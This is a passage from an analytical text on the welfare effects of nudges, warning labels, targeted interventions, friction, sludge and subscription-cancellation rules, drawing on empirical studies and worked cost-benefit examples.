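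These figures show that an average gain can disappear, but they are far too imprecise to show that fuel labels do harm. The covariance between people's biases and their reactions is especially uncertain, and changing it by one standard error would raise or lower the result by about $13. Allcott and colleagues also left out 822 people with extreme answers. When they left out fewer, the estimated covariance was about nine times as large, which would make the labels look beneficial, but that estimate was even less precise.

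The benchmark is also questionable. Participants' measured biases had a standard deviation of $735, but the less fuel-efficient car cost only about $304 a year more to fuel on average. Ignoring fuel costs can't explain errors that large. Many participants may have struggled to imagine free fuel. If so, their first answers were no more reliable than their later ones. Allcott and colleagues allow for random errors in measuring bias, but they have to assume that these errors are unrelated to how people react to the labels.

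### Warnings on sugary drinks

The second experiment involved real purchases. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 2,619 people, who chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks at various prices. About one in five received a pack they had chosen, and paid for it out of their $15 fee.

Allcott and colleagues estimated bias from a 28-question nutrition quiz and from how strongly people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should, because a cola's value to someone can't be calculated the way a fuel bill can. They counted people as unbiased if they scored as well as a dietitian and did not agree at all that they drank too many. By this measure, participants overvalued a sugary 12-pack by $2.56 on average. Costs to the health system added $1.22, so the total distortion was nearly as large as the usual $4 price.

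Participants then saw an enlarged nutrition table, a stop-sign warning, a graphic picture warning or no label. On average, the labels reduced the value participants placed on a pack of sugary drinks by 43 cents, about a ninth of the distortion. People with larger biases reacted less. The picture warning had the largest average effect, but its effect was just over a third as large among people who said they "definitely" drank too much as among everyone else.

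Without a tax, the labels had a net benefit of 11 cents a pack. The benefit would have been 18 cents if everyone had reacted equally. Combined with the best tax, the labels would do 7 cents of harm a pack.

These sums leave out how the labels make people feel. Participants who were asked to imagine receiving a pack of sugary drinks said they would pay, on average, about $2 to have the nutrition table on it and about $1 to keep the picture warning off. Including these amounts would make the nutrition table look excellent and the picture warning harmful. But nobody actually had to pay, and it is hard to believe that people would spend $2 on a label for a $4 pack.

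The measure of bias is based on comparing ordinary shoppers with people who seem well informed and self-controlled, a comparison that Naik and Reck criticised. Someone whose soda habit suits her may say she drinks too much only because she feels guilty. If so, the picture warning may have been better targeted at the people who needed it than the figures imply.

### Asking people what a nudge is worth

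Researchers can also ask people what they would pay to be nudged, which avoids having to measure mistakes. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, used this approach to study home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with that of about 100 similar homes nearby, award smiley faces for using less, and suggest ways to save. By 2015 the main supplier, Opower, was sending them to 15 million households. They still reach millions every year, according to *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026) by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency group.

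Officials usually judge these programmes by comparing the cost of the letters with the value of the energy saved. This leaves out any money households spent on insulation, any discomfort from colder rooms, and any bad feelings about how the letters rated them. Allcott and Kessler explain that letters that reduce gas use by the same amount can have opposite effects on welfare. If a letter gives people useful information, they gain by acting on it. If it only makes them feel guilty about every unit of gas they burn, it works like a tax that raises no money. Glaeser makes the same complaint about frightening health campaigns. If it makes people proud of every unit they save, they may gain more than the saving on the bill.

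Allcott and Kessler worked with a New York utility that sent reports to about 10,000 households, a randomly chosen half of those eligible. After one winter, they asked recipients to choose between, for example, a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque with four more reports. Anyone who took the second valued the reports at $1 or more. Other questions let people accept a smaller cheque to avoid further reports. The utility carried out each household's answer to one question, picked by lottery.

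According to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, recipients of home energy reports would pay about $2.80 on average for a second year of them. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% didn't want the reports even for free, and some of that group would give up money to avoid them. In a 2016 draft of the study, about 6% of respondents gave up at least $9 to avoid the reports.

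Recipients could opt out at any time by contacting the utility, but by the following September only 16 households had done so, about one in 600. If the survey respondents were typical, thousands of households were receiving letters they would rather not have had. A very low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that people welcome a nudge.

### How much the usual evaluation overstates the gain

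In the second winter, the reports reduced the average household's gas bill by about $4.91, but households valued the reports at only $2.80. Allcott and Kessler attribute the roughly $2.10 difference to the money, time, discomfort and unpleasant feelings involved in saving gas.

They then added the benefit of lower pollution and subtracted the cost of the reports and the utility's lost profit, which left a gain of 77 cents per household. Counting the whole $4.91 as a benefit would have put the gain at about $2.87, or 3.7 times as high. They estimate that this mistake could overstate the gains from all such programmes up to January 2017 by $620 million. They also find that choosing recipients with a prediction algorithm would double the gains.

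The neighbour comparison may account for some of the discomfort. Recipients whose version of the survey reminded them of it would pay 69 cents less than others, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Heavier gas users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. Yet removing the comparison would disappoint many recipients. Of the people interviewed by phone, 49% said they would like the reports less without it, and only 11% said they would like them more.

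### Do people know what a nudge does for them?

All of this assumes that people can foresee how the reports will affect them. That is more plausible here than it would be for newcomers, because Allcott and Kessler surveyed people who had already received reports for a winter. But recipients still overestimated how much money the reports saved. People who expected to save $10 more would pay about $1 more for the reports. If the expected savings caused that difference, overestimating them by $7 would be enough to account for the entire 77-cent gain.

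People could also undervalue a nudge. Someone who wrongly believes that she uses less gas than her neighbours may not want to find out, and whether to count her disappointment as a real loss is partly an ethical question. Allcott and Kessler looked for signs of this among people whose first report showed that they had been too optimistic. These people would pay about as much for more reports as anyone else.

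More than three-quarters of recipients gave no usable answer, and they may have cared less about the reports than those who did. Somewhat reassuringly, people who answered only after several phone calls would pay about as much for them as those who answered the first call.

The method suits energy reports better than it would suit many other nudges. Households know roughly what the reports are like after receiving four, and little is at stake. But a smoker who would pay to avoid a picture of diseased lungs might be protecting himself from pointless distress, or might be avoiding a warning that would make him quit. An analyst who distrusts the smoker's decision to buy cigarettes needs a reason to trust his decision about the warning.

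### Nudges that work through feelings

Other research suggests that unpleasant feelings are often concentrated in particular groups. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe, Morrison and Taubinsky, 2022) studied public recognition in experiments on exercise and charitable work. Publicising people's performance made them do more, but high performers gained from the recognition while low performers lost. An official who wanted people to exercise more would see attendance rise and might never learn how the least active members felt.

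Thunström, Gilbert and Jones-Ritten (2018), in *Nudges That Hurt Those Already Hurting*, tested a reminder that money spent on one thing is no longer available for others. It discouraged spending by people who already find spending painful, and had little effect on spendthrifts, the people it ought to help. Like the picture warning on soda, it had its largest effect on people who were already paying attention to the problem.

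### When a tax works better

*Judging Nudging* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2023) compares nudges with taxes and subsidies in three markets, using 304 estimates from earlier studies. In its main model, a nudge corrects at least part of people's mistakes, so it can narrow the gap between those who make large mistakes and those who make small ones. A tax changes the price by the same amount for everyone, so it can correct the average mistake and make people pay for harm to others, but it leaves the differences between people unchanged. Nudges do better than taxes when people's mistakes vary a lot and worse when the harm to others is large.

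| Market | Yearly gain per person or household from nudges | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | $127 | $97 |
| Flu vaccination | $29 | $65 |
| Household energy | $108 | $974 |

The difference for flu vaccination could be due to chance. For energy, taxes do much better than nudges because the damage from carbon emissions is much larger than the variation in people's mistakes.

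The $108 gain from energy nudges is about 140 times what Allcott and Kessler found for a second year of gas reports, partly because the nudges in the larger collection reduced electricity use by 4.8% on average, while the reports reduced gas use by about 1.1%. But List and colleagues also assume in their main model that any nudge that changes behaviour is correcting a mistake. Allcott and colleagues object that in their own data, people's reactions to labels had little to do with how mistaken they were.

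List and colleagues also tried assumptions less favourable to nudges. If nudges mislead people instead of correcting their mistakes, taxes look even better, but the preferred policy in each market stays the same. If nudges make people feel bad, the preferred policy can change for cigarettes and vaccination, but not for energy. The case for taxing energy is therefore the strongest of the three results, since taxes are preferred even if nudges correct mistakes. The case for nudges over cigarette taxes is weaker because it depends on how bad the warnings make smokers feel.

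## Targeting interventions at people predicted to be mistaken

Most of the policies described so far burden deliberate choosers because they apply to everybody. An official who could predict who was about to make a mistake could require only those people to wait a week. *Targeting* means applying an intervention only to people predicted to be mistaken.

No predictor is perfect. Suppose it picks out a share s of mistaken choosers and also, wrongly, a share f of deliberate ones. Leaving out running costs and firms' profits, the cost-benefit test values the two policies, per person, at

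applying it to everyone: pB − (1 − p)C

targeting: psB − (1 − p)fC

Subtracting the first from the second shows that targeting is better when

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p(1 − s)B

The left side is the burden that targeting spares deliberate choosers, and the right side is the help that mistaken choosers lose when the predictor fails to identify them.

Suppose 10% of people are mistaken, the policy is worth $200 to each of them, and the predictor correctly flags 70% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

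| Cost to each deliberate chooser (C) | Value per person if it applies to everyone | Value per person with targeting |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $18.20 | $13.80 |
| $10 | $11.00 | $13.10 |
| $30 | −$7.00 | $11.30 |
| $100 | −$70.00 | $5.00 |

Targeting does better than the universal policy once C reaches about $7.40. The universal policy does more harm than good once C passes $22, but the targeted one is worthwhile up to about $156. Targeting therefore adds little to a simple reminder, where C is small, and a lot to a long wait or a strict limit, where C is large.

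Even this fairly good predictor flags more deliberate choosers than mistaken ones. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 70 of the 100 who are mistaken and 90 of the 900 who chose deliberately. An official who treated a flag as proof of a mistake would be wrong about 90 of the 160 people flagged.

Many predictors estimate each person's probability q of being mistaken, so the official can choose how high q must be before she intervenes. Intervening is worthwhile when q is above C/(B + C), which is the break-even share applied to one person. In the example, this threshold is 1% when C is $2 and 13% when C is $30. When C is small, nearly everyone may be above the threshold, and the best targeted policy is then almost the same as a universal one.

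### The people most at risk may respond least

These formulas treat everyone who is mistaken as equally easy to help. An official might predict who is mistaken, who will change their behaviour, or who will be better off for changing it, and these may be different people. For example, even an official who could perfectly predict who drinks too much soda, and targeted the picture warning at them, would have sent it to the people it influenced least.

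Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar problem with reminders about student aid. American students have to renew their application for federal aid every year. In a 2017 trial at three community colleges in New York, a randomly chosen half of about 25,000 students received extra texts and emails about renewing. Of those who were sent the extra messages, 43% applied by the June deadline, compared with 37% of the others.

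The researchers then estimated how much of this gain the colleges would have kept if they could have sent reminders to only half of the students.

| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | less than a third |
| A random half | a half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects in a simpler model | 75% |

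Colleges would have done worse by targeting reminders at the students who seemed to need help most than by choosing students at random. Students who were unlikely to apply were also hard to persuade, partly because some had already dropped out. Reminders worked best on undecided students. The simpler model in the last row captures this by assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. A reminder that raises a 50% chance to 56% would raise a 5% chance only to about 6%.

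The colleges needed a randomised trial to estimate effects, but predicting who won't apply requires only old records. This helps explain why organisations often use such predictions to decide whom to target.

Still, reminding everybody achieves the full gain, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone. Targeting is useful here mainly if money or students' attention is scarce, or if the colleges can offer something better to students who don't respond to texts. The trial also measured applications rather than welfare. The deadline wasn't binding, and a student who had left college for good might have gained nothing by meeting it.

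### Choosing which nudge to send

Prediction can also help decide which nudge a person gets. Peer, Egelman and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge me right*, tried this with passwords. In a first online study, they tested five nudges on about 2,000 people and measured their decision-making styles, such as how much they enjoy hard thinking or depend on advice. In a second study, with 931 people, they used those results to choose between two nudges for each participant. One was a meter showing password strength, and the other was an estimate of how long a hacker would need to crack the password.

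The typical password would take 74 days to crack on ten rented servers with a matched nudge, 18 days with a nudge chosen at random, and 7 days with no nudge. People with matched nudges also chose stronger passwords than those randomly assigned to see the cracking time. This suggests that matching works better than the simpler policy of showing everyone the cracking time, even though the model predicted that this nudge would suit 85% of participants.

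Again, it isn't clear that the people who responded were better off. Participants were only playing the role of someone changing an email password. In the first study, just 61% could remember their new password a week later, and the second study didn't measure recall. Peer and colleagues hesitate to recommend such nudges for every website, because people can remember only so many strong passwords and would do better with software that stores them. The effects may also be brief. In *The nudge puzzle*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2021) found that the effects of their own security nudges did not last.

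### Sending fewer energy reports

Knittel and Stolper's *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (2025) also finds substantial gains from targeting home energy reports. It examines 15 trials covering 902,581 customers of New England's largest electric utility, making it much larger than Allcott and Kessler's study. The reports reduced a household's electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 1%, but predicted reductions ranged from 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours.

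Knittel and Stolper trained a model on half of a sample of about 247,000 households, then used it to choose recipients in the other half. They selected a household only if the expected benefit of the reports exceeded the $7 annual cost of sending them. The utility had sent reports to 83% of these households, for a net gain of 58 cents per household a year. Using the model to choose recipients lowered that share to 54% and raised the estimated gain to $2.79.

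Seven dollars is a small cost, but the reports were worth only about $7.70 to society for each household that received them. Targeting can greatly improve even a cheap intervention if its average benefit barely covers its cost.

The model used 14 household characteristics, including home value. A rule that used only past electricity consumption did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers used the 2014 trials to choose which households to write to in later trials, the most complicated of their other models selected none.

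Predictions about individual households are also less certain than the averages. In a 2020 draft, Knittel and Stolper predicted that the reports would lead some households to use up to 10 kilowatt-hours more, but in the published version they predicted reductions for all of them. Part of the benefit they estimated is what the reports are worth to a household. For this, they used Allcott and Kessler's survey of gas customers in New York to predict what similar people in New England would pay, without surveying the New England households.

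### Letting people choose for themselves

An official can also offer help to anyone who wants it, without predicting who needs it. Deliberate choosers lose almost nothing, because they can ignore the offer. The scheme is worth about psB per person, where s is the share of mistaken people who join. In the earlier example, if a quarter of them join, it is worth $5 per person whatever C is. That is better than the universal policy once C is above about $17, and better than the predictor once C is above $100.

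One voluntary scheme of this kind is a *commitment device*, which people use to restrict their own future choices. A gambler might ask a casino to refuse him entry, or set a monthly limit on his deposits. This works for people who expect to be tempted, but the more someone overestimates his self-control, the less likely he is to sign up. Suppose a limit takes $5 worth of effort to set up and would prevent a $200 loss if the gambler lost control. If the chance of that is 50%, he should value the limit at $100. But if he thinks the chance is 2%, the limit seems worth only $4 to him, so he doesn't set one.

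Even people who see the problem may put off signing up, like the employees who planned to save more and didn't.

Take-up can be low even when people can't lose money by joining. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, ran a trial with 3,870 Japanese households in the summer of 2020. For one week, households in a rebate programme earned 100 yen, about a dollar, for every kilowatt-hour they saved on hot afternoons. Only 37% of the households given the choice joined.

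The researchers randomly put some households in the programme, kept others out, and let a third group choose. They could then compare several ways of deciding who takes part.

| Who takes part | Net gain per household |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 121 yen |
| Anyone who wants to | 181 yen |
| Households that the planner selects | 186 yen |
| The planner puts some in, keeps some out and lets the rest choose | 477 yen |

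The best policy let 45% of households decide for themselves. Of these, the households that joined produced a gain of about 2,200 yen each, while those that declined would have caused a loss of about 740 yen each if the planner had made them join. The households in this group knew something about themselves that the planner's data didn't show. But the policy also automatically enrolled some households that would have declined, and these produced a gain of about 600 yen each that would have been lost if they had been free to choose.

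The gains in the table are savings for the electricity system minus the cost of running the programme. They don't measure whether a household was better off by its own standards, so the trial can't show that those who declined were mistaken. But a planner can use such a trial to find out, group by group, whether people's own choices serve a given goal. In a later paper, *Dynamic Targeting*, Ida and colleagues find that planners can do better by adjusting the assignment as they learn how people respond.

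In other settings, the people who would benefit most are sometimes less likely to volunteer. Campos, Bruhn and colleagues (2026), in *Who Chooses and Who Benefits?*, studied a school system in which families have to apply for places at schools of choice. These schools raised achievement, but the students who would have gained most were less likely to apply. In simulations, better information and cheaper travel did little to change this, while changing the rule that families must opt in did much more. By contrast, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2023), in *Selection on Welfare Gains*, found that the consumers who produced the largest gains from a new electricity price plan were more likely to choose it. An official can't assume either pattern without a trial.

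### Defaults copied from well-informed people

A default is usually the same for everyone, even when people want different things. American studies of wills found that 55% of married fathers but only 34% of married mothers left everything to their spouse, so any single rule for people who die without a will is wrong for many of them. *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) proposes giving each person their own default. The government or an industry body would pay a million Americans to study the options carefully and choose. Everyone else would get, by default, the options chosen by the people most similar to them in personality, background and past behaviour, and could still change them.

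This could make a default much less of a burden, because fewer people would need to opt out. It also relies on the choices of people who had time to think, rather than on an official's opinion about what people should want. The weak point is the matching, because two people who look alike in the data may want different things, as with the well-informed soda drinkers in the study by Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky.

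Personalised defaults won't necessarily help the people who make the most mistakes. Porat and Strahilevitz imagine a cautious shopper and an impulsive one who buy the same television and regret it the next day. The impulsive shopper would use a right to return often, and if both pay the same price, the cautious shopper would help to pay for the impulsive one's returns. Porat and Strahilevitz conclude that the efficient default is probably a right to return for the cautious shopper and none for the impulsive one, even though the impulsive shopper seems to have the greater need for it.

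Taking away an impulsive shopper's right to return purchases makes sense if he returns things only because other people bear the cost. But if he keeps buying by mistake, this takes protection away from the person asymmetric paternalism is meant to help. Charging him a higher price that covers his returns would let him keep the right, but he would then be paying for his own protection.

*Personalizing Mandatory Rules Contract Law* goes beyond defaults and proposes tailoring protections that people can't give up, on the grounds that uniform ones can raise prices and shrink markets. Targeting could achieve more here than it does with defaults, because mandatory rules tend to do more harm to people who choose deliberately. For the same reason, it would do more harm to deliberate choosers whom the predictor gets wrong.

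### Privacy and unequal treatment

Predicting people's mistakes requires information about them. In *Personalized Privacy*, a reply to Porat and Strahilevitz, Birnhack (2020) argues that people should be able to decide what happens to data about them. Peer and colleagues suggest keeping psychological scores on the user's own device, so that no company sees them. Another option is to collect less data. A utility already knows how much electricity its customers use, and Knittel and Stolper's results suggest that also knowing their incomes and home values would add little.

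Porat and Strahilevitz think people should be able to see and correct the profiles that determine their defaults. Allowing this may make the system easier to cheat. A Canadian credit-card company found that customers who bought carbon monoxide detectors, or felt pads for their furniture, were unusually likely to repay their debts. Once this became public, anyone who wanted a loan could buy felt pads to look more creditworthy. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that most such formulas will stay secret and that pretending to be someone else takes effort. Both points are reasonable, but secrecy will also make it harder for a person to show that the formula's prediction about him is wrong.

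Errors may also fall mainly on certain groups. A predictor that wrongly flags 10% of deliberate choosers overall might flag 30% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of the population and 5% of those outside it. If C is $30, deliberate choosers in that group lose $9 on average, and those outside it lose $1.50. Both amounts are less than the $30 that a universal policy would cost each of them. But being singled out can be insulting, especially for someone whom different predictors flag repeatedly, whereas a rule that makes everyone wait doesn't imply that anyone in particular is incompetent.

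### Using the same predictions to exploit people

A list of people about to make a mistake is also useful to anyone who would profit from the mistake. The introduction agency in Victoria targeted people this way when it picked out clients likely to change their minds. Peer and colleagues warn that companies or governments could design nudges to take advantage of people on low incomes, whose money worries leave them less attention for other decisions.

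Sellers will make such predictions whether or not officials do, so forbidding officials to use them would not protect anybody from sellers. Officials can still avoid adding to the danger by not creating a list that might leak or be sold, which favours universal policies when C is small. In the example where C is $2, targeting would require such a list and produce a worse result.

### Checking a prediction without knowing who is mistaken

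Measuring s and f requires knowing who is mistaken. The studies of reminders, passwords and rebates avoided this problem by measuring behaviour. A bank that wanted to flag mistaken withdrawals might similarly train a predictor on withdrawals that customers later reversed. But people who regret a withdrawal and never get round to reversing it would count as deliberate choosers. If half of mistaken customers are like this, the bank would estimate the value of targeting at about $3 per person in the example with a C of $30, when the true figure is $11.30. Worse, the predictor would learn to recognise people who correct their own mistakes, who need the least help.

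A better method is to ask a sample of people, such as a few thousand car buyers, what they believe about the price and running costs, correct any errors, and see who changes their mind. Researchers could then train a predictor on the answers. This would work for mistakes of fact. But when a customer understands a withdrawal and wants the money now, someone has to decide whether to label the choice a mistake, and the predictor will then label similar customers' choices the same way.

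## Friction, sludge and what they cost deliberate choosers

An official who can't predict who is mistaken can put a small obstacle in everyone's way, such as a form, a phone call or a trip to an office, hoping it will stop only the people who don't really want what they're choosing. *Friction* is the general name for time, effort or steps added to an action, whatever the purpose. It helps mistaken choosers who give up, but deliberate choosers have to either put up with the hassle or give up something worth having.

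If the hassle costs each person h, a share q of deliberate choosers give up, and each of those loses v, the average cost to a deliberate chooser is

C = (1 − q)h + qv

Suppose a pension fund requires a form for early withdrawals, which takes $5 worth of time to complete. Of the people with a good reason to withdraw, 96% finish the form. The other 4% give up and lose $1,500 each, perhaps because they borrow at a high interest rate instead. C, the average cost to a deliberate chooser, is then $4.80 + $60, or $64.80. An official who only timed people filling in the form would put it at $5. If the form is worth $200 to the average mistaken chooser, the share of mistaken choosers needed to break even is about 24%, but the official would calculate 2.4%.

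Nobody who weighed the money against the effort correctly would lose $1,500 to save $5 worth of effort. If everyone weighed them correctly, people would give up only when v was less than h, so C could never be more than h. The second term can get large when the hassle is far worse for some people than for most, as with women who can't arrange a second trip to an abortion clinic. It can also get large when the friction leads people to give up by mistake, because they put the form off, misunderstand it or wrongly expect a refusal.

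### Ordeals

The classic defence of friction comes from research on welfare benefits. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word *ordeal* for a pure burden that people must bear to qualify for help, such as a tedious application. Suppose a benefit would give one person 100 units of welfare and another 10. If applying would take 11 units from each, the second person doesn't apply and the first still gains 89. The government can then spend what it saved on people who need it more.

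An ordeal works even better if it is easier for the people who need the help. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a rule that Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would pay for certain care only in hospital. Most seriously ill patients would want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule is little burden to them and deters people who need the care less. But it also applied to a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, until President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

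Friction helps only if the people who drop out are those with least to gain. When it is meant to protect people from themselves, they should be people who would lose by going ahead. Deterring the right people is harder here than with welfare applicants, because people put up with friction according to how much they *think* they will gain. A man excited by a convertible on a sunny day overestimates what it is worth to him, so he will fill in a form to get it, while a careful buyer who only just prefers the car to his money may not bother. Friction is better suited to mistakes that people make half-heartedly or out of habit. To stop an excited buyer, it also has to give him something more, such as time to calm down.

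### Who gives up?

Benefit programmes provide the best evidence on who drops out. In theory, a hassle that takes time may deter high earners, whose time is worth more. But Deshpande and Li (2019) point out in *Who Is Screened Out?* that a hassle that takes mental effort can have the opposite effect, because a complicated form may be hardest to fill in for the people who most need the money.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports the most favourable test, which studied a cash programme for very poor families in 400 Indonesian villages. In half the villages, families had to apply by travelling up to a few kilometres, queuing and answering questions about their possessions. In the others, officials listed families who seemed poor, visited them at home and automatically enrolled those who passed the same asset test. Where families had to apply, recipients were poorer,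 consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest families were twice as likely to receive the money.

Part of the reason is that officials missed many poor families when they drew up their lists. But Alatas and colleagues found that asking families to apply would still have selected a poorer group than visiting every household. They attribute this to better-off families not applying because they expected to fail the test. The programme paid about $130 a year for six years. The poorest families rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, which made an application worth up to about $310. A family with twice the qualifying income had at most a 5–10% chance, which made its application worth $40–80.

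Moving the registration site further away reduced applications without making the pool of applicants poorer. Even in the villages where applying worked well, only about 60% of the very poor applied. The rest passed up a good chance of receiving several hundred dollars to avoid losing at most half a day's work.

Deshpande and Li found a much worse pattern in the United States. They studied 118 closures of Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who gets them. A closure added about 10 minutes to the drive to the nearest office and about five minutes to the wait there. Applications from the area fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. Each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, so roughly four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with a little over half of applicants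 ordinarily.

| Type of applicant | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 5% |
| Successful only after an appeal | 34% |
| Successful at once, with a condition that might improve | 17% |
| Successful at once, with a condition unlikely to improve | 3% |

The first and last figures are small enough to be due to chance. The friction mostly deterred people in the middle, who had real disabilities but less obvious cases. It also deterred 14% of applicants who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% of college graduates.

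Only 4% of the fall came from the longer drive, while just over half came from congestion at neighbouring offices. That congestion also reduced applications from people whose own office had stayed open. An official who considered only the people served by the closed office would have missed those losses.

Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. That estimate uses the government's own standard for who is disabled enough to deserve help. If only the most severely disabled deserve help, the closures were beneficial, because those applicants persisted and the government saved money on everyone else. We can't tell which standard is right from data on who dropped out.

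Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of removing friction. They studied about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those they didn't contact had enrolled. A letter saying they probably qualified raised this to 11%, and adding an offer of help over the phone raised it to 18%.

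The people who joined because of the letters or the help were less needy than those who joined without them. About 44% received only the minimum of $16 a month, compared with about 20% of those who would have enrolled anyway. The friction had been keeping out people with less to gain, which seems to support ordeals. But 70% of the people who received a letter never called, and they were sicker and seemed poorer than those who did, with medical bills nearly twice as high the previous year.

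Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that applying for assistance takes about five hours, worth $75 at most. For a needier applicant, the expected benefit over three years was $4,806, after allowing for a one-in-four chance of refusal. Not applying makes sense only if the shame of receiving assistance feels like a loss of about $4,700, or if people think they have almost no chance of getting it. The second explanation seems likelier to me for many of them, because a reminder postcard made a noticeable difference and would do little to reduce shame.

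### Why the studies disagree

The friction in Indonesia was mostly travel and queuing, which take no special skill. Americans applying for disability benefits have to assemble medical records and describe their treatment, work history and daily activities in detail. That is much harder for people with little education or a mental illness, and the offices that closed had helped applicants do it.

People's expectations also differed. Better-off Indonesians could guess that a family with a motorbike and a solid roof would fail a test based on possessions. Americans with weak claims to disability benefits seem to have been less sure they would be rejected, since the closures hardly deterred them. Friction sorts people well only if they have a fairly accurate idea of what they stand to gain.

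The food-assistance trial doesn't contradict either result as directly as it seems to, because it shows who responds to a letter, and people who don't open their post can't respond. The friction may have been keeping out both the least needy and the most needy, while the letters reached only the least needy.

Friction may not be worthwhile even when the people who drop out have little to gain. *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (Shepard and Wagner, 2023) studied a health insurance scheme that stopped enrolling people automatically and made them pick a plan. This small task reduced take-up by 33%, as much as a 57% rise in premiums would have done. Those who dropped out were younger and healthier, so they valued insurance less. But they were also the cheapest to insure, so keeping them out saved little. They were also poorer, so the task excluded people the subsidies were meant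 to help.

### Sludge and administrative burden

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2021 edition) uses *sludge* for friction that makes it harder for people to get something that would make them better off by their own standards. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use a related term, *administrative burden*, for friction in dealings with the state. Their 2018 book of that name divides it into the burdens of learning about a programme, the burdens of complying with its rules, and psychological burdens such as stigma and stress.

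Separating these costs is useful because each needs a different remedy. In Pennsylvania, the letter mainly reduced learning costs, and the phone help also reduced compliance costs. Automatic enrolment can remove most of both. In his newsletter post *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, Moynihan notes that nearly everyone eligible receives Social Security and Medicare Part B, which come close to enrolling people automatically.

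Businesses create sludge too, often deliberately. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines *dark patterns* as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into acting. Its experiment offered survey participants a fictitious plan to protect their data against identity theft. According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% accepted on an ordinary screen, 26% with mild dark patterns, and 42% with aggressive ones.

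About 31 of every 42 people who accepted under the aggressive version would probably have refused a plain offer. Counting people who abandoned the survey as refusals reduces the aggressive version's acceptance rate from 42% to 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight abandoned it. A customer who left a shop in the same way might also go without whatever she had come to buy.

### Cancelling a subscription

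With subscriptions, the friction comes at cancellation. In the study by Einav and colleagues, obstacles to cancelling roughly doubled sellers' revenue on average, but the estimates vary widely between services. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary of an earlier version, reports extra revenue ranging from 14% to more than 200% of what sellers would earn if everyone cancelled as soon as they stopped valuing the service.

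If a seller defends a compulsory phone call as protection for people who cancel by accident or in anger, the formula gives a way to check that claim. Suppose 100 people set out to cancel, and three of them would regret it and lose $50 each. The call takes $5 worth of time to complete. Of the 97 who are right to leave, a fifth give up and pay another $120 before they try again. For each of the 97, C averages $4 + $24, or $28. If the call stops all three mistakes, it saves those customers $150 in total and costs the other 97 about $2,700. Letting people restart at the old price within a week would protect the three almost as well, and the 97 could ignore it.

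In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the subscription study, Strulov-Shlain argues that the remedy depends on why people don't cancel. Making it easier to cancel won't help subscribers who have forgotten that they are paying. They might do better with a subscription that ends unless they renew it.

But that adds friction for people who want to stay. Strulov-Shlain mentions that renewing may take effort too, so some people whose subscriptions lapsed when the bank replaced their card may have valued the service but never got round to entering the new number. Losing a streaming service this way is a small loss, but someone whose insurance lapses might not find out until after a fire.

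### Rules on easy cancellation

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer regulator, issued a "click-to-cancel" rule. It would have made sellers disclose important terms clearly, get customers' express consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The rule applied to negative options, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as sales terms that treat a customer's silence as consent to be charged.

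A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, just before it was due to take effect. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the FTC had failed to carry out a preliminary analysis that the law requires. The court didn't object to easy cancellation itself. In February 2026 the agency formally restored its previous rule, from 1973. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, that rule covers only "prenotification" plans, in which a seller announces a product and sends it unless the customer declines, as some book clubs do.

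The FTC started again on 11 March 2026, asking for comments on whether to write a new rule. The law firm BCLP expects the process to take years, and as of late 2026 the country has no federal click-to-cancel rule. The FTC can still sue companies under older laws, chiefly the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, and has done so over Amazon Prime and Uber's subscription service. Roughly 30 states have their own laws, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

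New York City has gone further by requiring businesses, since 1 October 2026, to make cancelling as easy as signing up, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). The European Union's withdrawal button is narrower in one respect, because it doesn't help a subscriber who loses interest in the eighth month, after the withdrawal period has ended.

New York's standard is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the steps to sign up and to cancel without knowing anything about the customers. It is reasonable for subscriptions, since few people cancel by mistake and most of those who do can sign up again. It would be a poor standard for closing a pension, where a mistake can be expensive and permanent.

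### Telling protection from sludge

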